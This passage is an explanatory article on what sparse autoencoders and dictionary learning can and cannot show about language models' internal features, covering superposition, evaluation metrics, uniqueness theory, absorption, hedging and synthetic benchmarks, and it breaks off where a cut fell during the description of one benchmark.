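# What the success of unsupervised feature discovery does and does not prove about neural networks

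## Dictionary learning and the claims made from its success

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that approximate each vector (list of numbers) in a large collection as a weighted sum of a few components from a shared set of vectors, called the dictionary. The methods are unsupervised, meaning that the algorithm finds the components without being told what they should represent. Vision researchers applied dictionary learning to photographs in the 1990s. Since 2023, other researchers have applied it on a large scale to the internal states of language models, mostly using a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

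An SAE breaks a language model's internal state into thousands or millions of directions, and people can put a short label on many of them, such as "Arabic script", "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "a bug in a piece of code". The further conclusion that these labels name the variables the model computes with combines several claims, and evidence that is good enough for the weakest of them may have no bearing on the strongest.

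### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of several hundred to many thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector is a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately using simple units called neurons. The network's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, in the residual stream or in the neurons.

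Trying to interpret such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this, with several unrelated meanings, is called polysemantic.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a variable that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others, and reading one feature also picks up some of those it overlaps with. The overlap does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

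The smallest example comes from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each present independently with probability p, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If p is 1%, it accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the features are.

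A companion idea, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that each feature has its own fixed direction, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. If both hypotheses are correct, finding a network's features is a dictionary-learning problem.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because they can also occur without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy calculation in which sharing a neuron between features lowers the prediction loss. With one on-off neuron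 and four equally common features, each predicting a different next token, the average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its own input. The input x is one activation vector from the network under study. The encoder computes a value for each hidden unit, and there are usually many more hidden units than entries in x:

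zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights and bᵢ a learned constant. The decoder rebuilds the input from these values,

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a learned vector of length one and c is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all of these, over millions or billions of activation vectors, to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with activity in the hidden layer and is weighted by a coefficient λ that the experimenter sets. Neither term depends on what the studied network does with x afterwards.

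A latent is a hidden unit together with its pattern of activity and its decoder direction dᵢ. Most papers call latents "features", but that word implies that each latent matches a variable the studied network represents, which should be established by evidence.

In an example with two dimensions and three latents, let x = (3.1, 3.9), with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights equal the decoder directions, with b₁ = b₂ = −4, b₃ = 0 and c = 0. Before the ReLU, the latents receive 3.1 − 4 = −0.9, 3.9 − 4 = −0.1, and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The reconstruction is therefore 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of about 0.02. At λ = 1, the loss is 5.00. Latents 1 and 2 could reconstruct x perfectly, with values 3.1 and 3.9, but the loss at this λ would be higher, at 7.00.

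With the sparsity penalty lowered to λ = 0.1, latent 3 at 4.875 and latent 1 at 0.175 together rebuild x exactly for a loss of 0.505, against 0.518 for latent 3 alone at its old value. Whether x consists of one component or two therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ. Decompositions of real activations also depend on the penalty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied it and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments.

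SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. The ReLU SAE just described relies on the penalty, which also shrinks the values of the latents that stay active. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the K largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, so K is an average and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it. Matryoshka SAEs use a similar cut but arrange the latents in nested groups, with smaller groups inside larger ones. Each group is trained to reconstruct the input on its own, which pushes the latents in the smallest groups towards general patterns.

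### What counts as success

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers use indirect measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual ones.

Two of these measures concern the reconstruction. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average vector. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The two are best read together, because an SAE can easily reach high explained variance if there is no limit on how many latents it uses.

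The auto-interpretability score tests the labels given to latents. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, GPT-4 receives five text fragments that strongly activate a latent and writes a description. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the latent's activity, token by token, on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Korznikov and colleagues use a simpler test, in which a model uses the description to judge whether each of 100 text sequences activates the latent. Half of them do, and the score is the share of correct answers. A worthless description scores around 0 on the correlation test and around 0.5 on the classification test, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. Both tests measure only how well a description predicts when a latent is active, so the scores would be the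 same if the rest of the network did not use the latent.

Sparse probing starts from a concept people have chosen in advance, such as positive sentiment or a person's profession. The experimenter picks the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, often only one, and trains a simple classifier on those alone. High accuracy means that the SAE represents the concept with few latents.

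Causal editing means changing the network's activations and observing the effect on its output. In the RAVEL test, the experimenter encodes the token "Paris" with the SAE, replaces the values of some latents with those from "Tokyo", decodes the result and lets the model continue. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others. Causal editing is the only one of these measures that involves the network's later computation. However, an optimiser picks the latents to swap, so a good score does not necessarily mean that any single latent does what its label suggests.

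### The founding results

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, began with a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP of 512 neurons, which is about the smallest language model that has the problem. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. In that dictionary, 168 latents never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

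The other latents were much easier to interpret than neurons. One of the researchers scored a sample of both without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the researcher could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, a judgment it called very subjective. In another test, a language model used the description of a latent to judge which next tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time, against 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than the blind scores, because SAE training does not use a latent's effect on the output.

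The paper left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It said only that similar latents had appeared in a second transformer, which suggested that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

Cunningham and colleagues independently trained SAEs on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. On average, their latents had higher auto-interpretability scores than neurons, random directions, or components from principal component analysis (PCA) or independent component analysis. Scores varied widely between latents. The first five in one dictionary, taken in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latents' average advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last.

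"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" includes a causal test on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody, where the model should answer "Bob". Copying the values of some latents from a run with a different name in Bob's place moved the model's prediction towards the new name, with fewer changes than PCA components needed. The paper concludes that its method can resolve superposition in language models. This claim goes further than the results, which show that latents are more convenient than PCA components for this edit but don't establish that they are the features the model had superposed.

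The best-known result is from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead. One of the live latents responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers clamped this latent to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for code errors to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code, while clamping it to a low value made the model predict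 a faulty program's output as though the fault were absent.

Templeton and colleagues considered such steering compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the latents. They also wrote that they had probably found only a small fraction of the features in that one layer, perhaps orders of magnitude too few, and that the objective they optimised was only a proxy for what they cared about.

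### A success with no network inside

A much older result complicates the inference from labels to networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) applied dictionary learning to photographs of natural scenes. They modelled each image patch as a weighted sum of patterns, required most of the weights to be close to zero, and let the algorithm find the patterns. It found small, oriented, edge-like filters, each tuned to detail of a particular size, much like the patterns that simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) dealt with dictionaries that, like an SAE's, have more patterns than the input has dimensions.

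Olshausen and Field derived their filters from the statistics of photographs, using only the photographs as data. They did not record from cells or decompose a brain or an artificial network. The filters' likeness to the cortex was therefore a separate finding, which others could check against decades of recordings. This made the result attractive to neuroscientists. As *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts, it also fitted Horace Barlow's hypothesis that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active as possible.

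The same result is a reason for caution when interpreting language models. A model's activations are a function of text, and text is full of sparse, nameable regularities: scripts, topics, programming languages, landmarks. An SAE might recover those regularities from almost any function that gives different outputs for different texts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that dictionary learning on activations mixes properties of the data with properties of the model. This doesn't show that SAE latents reflect only the data. A network trained to predict text should also learn the regularities of text, so many of the same latents would be expected whether they come from the data alone or from what the model has learned.

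### Five claims about one latent

Someone who says that an SAE has found a network's features might mean five different things. Latent 3,450, which responds to Arabic script, can illustrate all five. It comes from the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied.

The claims run roughly from weak to strong, but each doesn't necessarily imply the one before it. For example, a direction can influence the output without being one of the network's own units. Shi and colleagues give the same caveat about their six-level scale, which runs from a feature being statistically present in the activations to an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was never fitted to. Their scale has no level for whether training put the feature there, and the history of sparse coding suggests that this question is worth asking separately.

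The *structure claim* is that the activations contain sparse structure that people can label. The evidence is good for the Arabic latent. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. To support the claim for a whole dictionary, researchers must test latents drawn at random. The labels must predict when those latents are active on new text, and do so better than labels for neurons or PCA components predict theirs. Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic latent because Arabic characters are easy for a computer to recognise, so it was not a random draw.

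The *learning claim* adds that the structure is there because the network was trained. Arabic is a hard case for this claim because its letters reach the model as a small set of distinctive tokens, and even a network with random weights turns different tokens into different vectors. An SAE might therefore find a feature that responds to Arabic in an untrained network. The claim should be tested against a null model, which is a comparison case built to lack the property in question. Here, the null model is the same architecture with random weights, given the same text and the same SAE training. Bricken and colleagues ran such a comparison and concluded that training had added structure.

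The *unit claim* is that the latents are the network's own variables, rather than one of many equally good ways to divide up its activations. The Arabic latent looks like weaker evidence for this claim, because it doesn't fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent fires in exactly those places. A third fires on the first half of characters that are split into two tokens. Other dictionaries may divide the activations differently. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs from 512 to 4,096 and then 16,384 latents, the number devoted to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, rose from one to three to many more. In favour of the claim, a second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, yielded an Arabic latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original. But because both transformers were trained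 on the same Arabic text, one would also expect this agreement if the latent came from the text. Stronger support would be a proof that the decomposition is unique under realistic conditions, or dictionaries that agree latent by latent when trained with new random seeds and different sizes.

The *use claim* is that the network's later computation depends on the latent in the way its label implies. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, and when they held it at its maximum, the model's output matched the label. This is causal evidence, but from an easy setting, since a latent in a one-layer model feeds almost directly into the output. In deeper networks, the tests must be stricter. A hard enough push in nearly any direction changes what a model writes, so the intervention has to keep the latent within its normal range,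 produce the particular change expected from the label, and do so better than equally large pushes along directions chosen some other way. Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum fails the first condition.

The last claim, the *mechanism claim*, is that the latents and the connections between them describe nearly completely how the network computes. For the Arabic latent, the description would have to explain how the weights compute its value from the preceding tokens, how that value combines with others to favour one letter over another, and how little of the model's behaviour is left unexplained. Researchers would then have to replace the network with the description and get the same behaviour, including under interventions that played no part in building it. A better test would use a network whose algorithm researchers already know, so that they could compare the description with the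 truth. The founding papers did not claim to have shown this. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the question they were least able to answer was how much of the model their latents explained, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether their latents faithfully capture what the model computes.

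## When sparse reconstruction determines the features, in theory

Without further conditions, good scores for reconstruction and sparsity do not establish the unit claim, because a dictionary other than the true one can also rebuild a network's activations accurately from a few latents at a time. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, notes that a dictionary with as many entries as there are samples can simply be a copy of the samples. One entry then rebuilds each activation vector perfectly, so the explained variance and the L0 are both 1. Mathematicians have worked out what conditions the data and the dictionary's size must meet to exclude such alternatives.

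### Conditions for a unique dictionary

The theorems assume that the data arose as the linear representation hypothesis describes:

x = Df + noise

Here x is an activation vector with n entries, the m columns of D are the feature directions, and f lists the features' strengths. At most k entries of f are non-zero. The learner is given many examples of x and must find both D and the f that produced each example. It can recover them only up to order and scale, because renumbering the features, or doubling a column of D while halving that feature's values, leaves every x unchanged. Neither change would affect how the features are interpreted.

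In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer proved a uniqueness theorem for the case without noise. The theorem assumes that any 2k columns of D are linearly independent, so two different combinations of k features never produce the same x. It also assumes that, for every possible set of k features, at least k + 1 samples contain those features at randomly drawn strengths. Then, with probability one, any dictionary with m columns that reproduces all the samples, using at most k active entries for each, is D up to order and scale, regardless of which algorithm found it.

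For example, when k = 2, samples that contain features 1 and 2 fill out a plane, and so do samples that contain features 1 and 3. A rival dictionary with two active entries per sample must produce the same planes. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, and a counting argument shows that the rival dictionary must contain that direction too.

Almost every matrix meets the independence condition if n is at least 2k, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. The requirement for varied data is much harder to meet. With 4,096 features and ten present at a time, the theorem assumes about 4 × 10³⁰ samples, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. That many samples is sufficient but not necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar's version needs far fewer combinations of features, though still a great many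 samples of each. Its key condition is that each feature is the only one common to all the combinations in which it appears. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10 by 10 grid, the 20 combinations formed by the rows and columns are enough, because any row and column share exactly one feature.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise and for a wrong guess about the number of features. In the grid example, a learned dictionary of 110 columns that meets the other conditions still contains at least 90 of the 100 true directions, up to an error proportional to the noise. A dictionary of fewer than 100 columns cannot reconstruct the data accurately enough to qualify. The guarantee holds only if the error on every sample stays below a threshold that depends on D. With larger errors, one column halfway between two features could replace both. The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet left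 up to 35% of the variance unexplained, which is not obviously small enough.

### Finding the dictionary

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, an algorithm still has to find it. Tillmann proved that finding the dictionary with the sparsest exact representation is NP-hard, even when D has only as many columns as rows. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a result within a large factor of the best sparsity. SAE training is closer to minimising the reconstruction error under a limit on the number of active latents. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) proves this version NP-hard too, even for a dictionary of two entries with one active at a time.

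Hardness results concern the worst case, and some easier cases can be solved quickly. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers D with high probability if D is square, there is no noise, and the features occur independently. Across the samples, the values of each entry of x form a sequence that is a mixture of the features' sequences. Mixing two sparse sequences usually gives a less sparse one, so the sparsest sequences that can be formed from the data belong to single features, and linear programming can find them. The guarantee holds when the number of features present at once is at most on the order of √n. Algorithms of this style fail once that number reaches the order of √(n log n). The guarantee does not cover SAEs, because they usually have many more latents than the activations have dimensions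 and because linguistic features are not independent.

An SAE's encoder may also fail to compute the right f even with the right D, because it applies a linear map and a threshold but does not search for the best combination of features for each input. Shi and colleagues compare linear readouts with sparse optimisation, which does this search. A linear map that reads back every combination needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features present, while sparse optimisation can use a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

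In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed that a simplified version of the SAE training loss is piecewise biconvex. The loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, so every local minimum is then a global one. It is also convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, as long as the set of features that activates each latent stays the same. The loss is not convex in both together, and training can stall at points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce it. Tang and colleagues call these points partial minima, and describe them as spurious if a better solution exists elsewhere.

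In their smallest example, two perpendicular features are equally common, and only one of the two available latents may be active at a time. Latent 1 responds to both features and always outputs (½, ½), while latent 2 is dead. The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1 in total, although a solution with no error exists. Small adjustments do not reduce the error, because latent 2 stays inactive. If latent 1 instead represented the first feature perfectly and ignored the second, the total error would also be 1, so the reconstruction loss gives no reason to prefer the clean latent to the mixed one.

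The general theorem covers any division of the features into groups where at least one group has several members and some encoder can activate one latent per group. Each such division has a partial minimum with an error above zero. This proves that training could stall at many kinds of wrong solutions. How often it does is a question for experiments. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found no type of SAE that recovered the features perfectly, even on synthetic data built to follow the linear model.

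Tang and colleagues also found solutions with almost no reconstruction error that recover none of the true features. This doesn't contradict Hillar and Sommer, because the simplified loss has no sparsity penalty. If a single latent reconstructs a feature that occurs alone, the latent's decoder direction must match the feature's. Solutions that miss the true features must therefore use at least two latents for each feature, so a strict enough limit on L0 would exclude them.

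The simplified loss also treats features as if they occurred one at a time, and the bound on the resulting error is informative only if inputs contain well under one feature on average. Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark is outside that range. Each of its 1,000 features is present about 1% of the time, so an input contains about ten on average. Their proposed remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions already known, for example from labelled data, so it supplies some of the information that reconstruction does not provide.

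### Absorption

Some failures would occur even if training always found the lowest loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one caused by the sparsity penalty. It arises when one feature, the child, occurs only together with another, the parent. For example, "is the word 'short'" is a child of "starts with S".

In their toy model, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. The two directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1. An SAE with two latents can give each feature its own latent, or it can replace the child's latent with one that represents parent and child together.

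| Input | Share of inputs | Active with separate latents | Active after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 5% | parent, child | merged |
| Neither | 75% | none | none |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, which allows decoder vectors of any length, merging lowers the penalty from 0.30λ to 0.25λ. If the length is fixed at one, the merged latent needs a value of √2 and the penalty is about 0.27λ, which is still lower than 0.30λ. The resulting parent latent fires only when the parent is present, but it misses the fifth of the parent's occurrences in which the child is also present.

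The same pattern appears in language models. One SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires there instead. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much. When Chanin and colleagues deleted it, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. When they first removed its "starts with S" component, deleting the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption may also explain the gaps in the Arabic latent's response to "al-".

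Absorption breaks a condition of the uniqueness theorem. The child feature never occurs without the parent, so it is not the only feature common to all the sets in which it appears. Such hierarchies are common in language. For example, every mention of a poodle is also a mention of a dog.

### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, and that the reconstruction error causes this rather than the sparsity penalty.

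Let the parent occur alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and let the SAE have a single latent. Its direction has a component a along the parent and b along the child, with a² + b² = 1. If the latent's value is the projection of the input onto this direction, the expected squared error is

0.3b² + 0.1(a − b)²

The first term is the error introduced when the parent occurs alone, and the second is the error that remains when both occur. A pure parent latent (a = 1, b = 0) has an error of 0.100. The best latent has a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.29, with an error of about 0.070. A sparsity penalty with λ = 0.1 increases the loss from mixing by only about 0.001, so it hardly changes the result.

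A latent can mix two features even without a strict hierarchy between them. When the researchers made the features only correlated, the latent still picked up some of the second feature unless the sparsity penalty was high. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second feature, and raising the penalty did not help. A wider SAE, with two latents, learned both correlated features correctly.

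Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can tell directly whether an SAE is wide enough. Chanin and colleagues therefore added 64 latents to existing SAEs, continued training, and measured how much more the old decoder directions moved along the new ones than along random directions. Clean latents should not move in this way. The old latents moved most in narrow SAEs, but still moved at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took a component away from an older latent for the HTML attribute that links to them.

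Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption at the expense of more hedging. Training the inner groups to reconstruct the input on their own discourages absorption, but each group is in effect a narrow SAE, which leads to hedging. In a toy model, weighting the inner group's loss at 0.25 made the two errors roughly cancel, though a single weight cannot always balance them for every feature.

### The wrong number of active latents

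An SAE with enough latents can still learn the wrong features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 perpendicular features, with an average of 11 present at once, and trained SAEs with different numbers of active latents (L0). With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, it learned mixtures of correlated features and had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's error of 4.88 when also limited to 5 active latents.

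Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, because some small change towards mixed latents always reduces the expected error. They also started an SAE at the correct solution for five features, with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved it away. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but it leaves many latents correct, whereas setting it too low degrades every latent.

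This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. Below the true L0, a wrong dictionary scores better on such a plot than the right one. As an alternative, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the decoder directions overlap on average, since mixed latents share components. In the toy model, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In two language models, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the measure is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one, and its rationale assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular.

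### Features that are not single directions

So far, every feature has had one fixed direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues that found language models represent some concepts as circles, which do not fit that assumption. Suppose a network represented the time of day as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). Four latents, pointing along the positive and negative axes, would reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. Rotating all four by the same angle gives another dictionary that is just as accurate and, if all times are equally common, has the same average sparsity penalty. People could label the latents "around noon" or "early evening" and predict their activity well, even though the network represents time as one circular variable and has no separate units for those times.

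*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends the point to other curved concepts. An ordinary SAE can capture such a concept only with a group of latents whose combinations cover the whole curve. A method that treats concepts as points would instead place landmarks along the curve and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of a few of them, so it would find different components in the same activations.

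According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), ordinary SAEs also differ in which concepts they can reliably find, because each type's encoder suits only concepts arranged in a certain way. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs need a flat boundary to separate the activations that contain a concept from those that do not. TopK SAEs need concepts to be separable by angle and to occupy the same number of dimensions each. An SAE can miss a concept that doesn't meet these conditions, so the choice of architecture partly determines which features a researcher can discover.

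### What a proof of uniqueness would establish

Garfinkle and Hillar point out that one can, in principle, check a proposed dictionary and its codes against their conditions, although no efficient general procedure is known. If an SAE passed, this would show that no different dictionary of the same size describes the activations as accurately and sparsely, which is a weaker result than the unit claim.

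In the absorption example, the nonempty inputs are two vectors, "parent" and "parent plus child". A dictionary containing exactly these two vectors needs only one active entry per input and satisfies Hillar and Sommer's conditions for k = 1, so it is provably the only dictionary of its size that is this sparse. Two training runs could agree on it perfectly, but it is still wrong about the two features that generated the data, "parent" and "child".

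In theory, then, accurate sparse reconstruction recovers a network's features if the activations are sums of fixed directions, if the features occur in varied enough combinations, and if the SAE's width and L0 suit the number of features. The training loss doesn't measure whether these conditions hold, so a researcher who infers the unit claim from a low loss is assuming that they do.

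## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Researchers use synthetic activations to find out how often SAE training learns the wrong features. They choose a set of feature directions, add a few of them together at random strengths to produce each activation vector, and train an SAE on the vectors alone. Then they check how many of the chosen directions appear among the SAE's decoder directions.

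Synthetic data with known features are built to fit the linear representation hypothesis. If an SAE reconstructs the data well but misses the features, good reconstruction is not enough to show that an SAE has found features, and there is no reason to trust reconstruction more on a language model. If the SAE finds the features, the method works when its assumptions hold, but this is no evidence that they hold in a language model.

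### An early success

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran a test of this kind in 2022 at the AI company Conjecture and described it in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Their data had twice as many random feature directions as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers measured recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each true feature, they took the highest similarity with any decoder direction, then averaged over the features.

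A plain ReLU SAE recovered almost all the features across a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and with dictionaries of up to eight times as many latents as there were features. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the SAE might learn directions that reconstruct the data well but aren't the true ones. It did learn such directions when the penalty was too low.

Conjecture's researchers could tell which penalties were suitable only because they knew the true features. They therefore looked for signs of good settings that didn't require this knowledge, such as the point at which latents begin to die, or agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that agreement suggests correctness because dictionaries can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Absorption is a counterexample, since two runs can agree on the same merged latents. The signs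 worked on the toy data, but results on a small six-layer language model looked so different that the researchers could not tell whether the SAE had found the model's features. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy result, and describes the original method as working on simulated data but struggling on real models.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

Two features per dimension is a mild case, since SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature occurred independently of the others, and about 20 were present at a time. They trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

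When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much variance with the wrong directions. In a dictionary of 3,200 random directions unrelated to the data, the one best aligned with a given 100-dimensional vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so using it removes about 0.35², or 12%, of the vector's squared length. Repeating this on the remainder, for 20 steps in total, would leave about 0.88²⁰, or 8%. A greedy search through a random dictionary could therefore explain roughly nine-tenths of the variance, even if the data were pure noise. An SAE's encoder does not search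 this way and so does worse, but a limit of 20 active latents out of 3,200 is still a weak constraint in only 100 dimensions.

In a second version of the data, the features' frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples down to about one in 300,000, which is closer to the long-tailed pattern seen in practice. All four SAEs now explained about the same share of the variance (0.71), but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

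These percentages make the SAEs look somewhat worse than they are, because they count every feature equally. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7% of features account for half of all occurrences. An SAE that found only those would still describe much of what happens on a typical input. But it would miss the other, rarer 93% of features, and one couldn't tell this from its explained variance.

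It is unclear why TopK did so much better. It keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, although the true number of active features varies by four or five either way. BatchTopK, which allows for such variation, failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They also regard its advantage as an artifact of the toy data, because on a real language model, TopK and other SAEs scored not much higher on benchmarks than dictionaries with randomly fixed parts. However, those benchmarks don't measure recovery, so they can't show whether TopK found more of the real features.

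Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that independent features are unrealistic, but argue that more realistic data would only be harder. It might be easier in one respect, because active features interfere less with each other when there are more dimensions for each one. The synthetic data have one active feature for every five dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, an SAE with an L0 of 100 has one active latent for every 23 dimensions.

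### A larger benchmark with structured features

SynthSAEBench has more dimensions and more structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

About two-thirds of the features are arranged in 128 trees, where a feature can have four children. For example, "animal" might have "dog" and "bird" among its children. To produce a sample, the generator first picks which features are present, with mild correlations between them. It removes any child whose parent is absent, and if several siblings are present, it keeps one at random. It then gives each remaining feature a random strength and adds up their directions, scaled by those strengths. A child's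 strength rises and falls with its parent's.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models are also too narrow. They score recovery in three ways:

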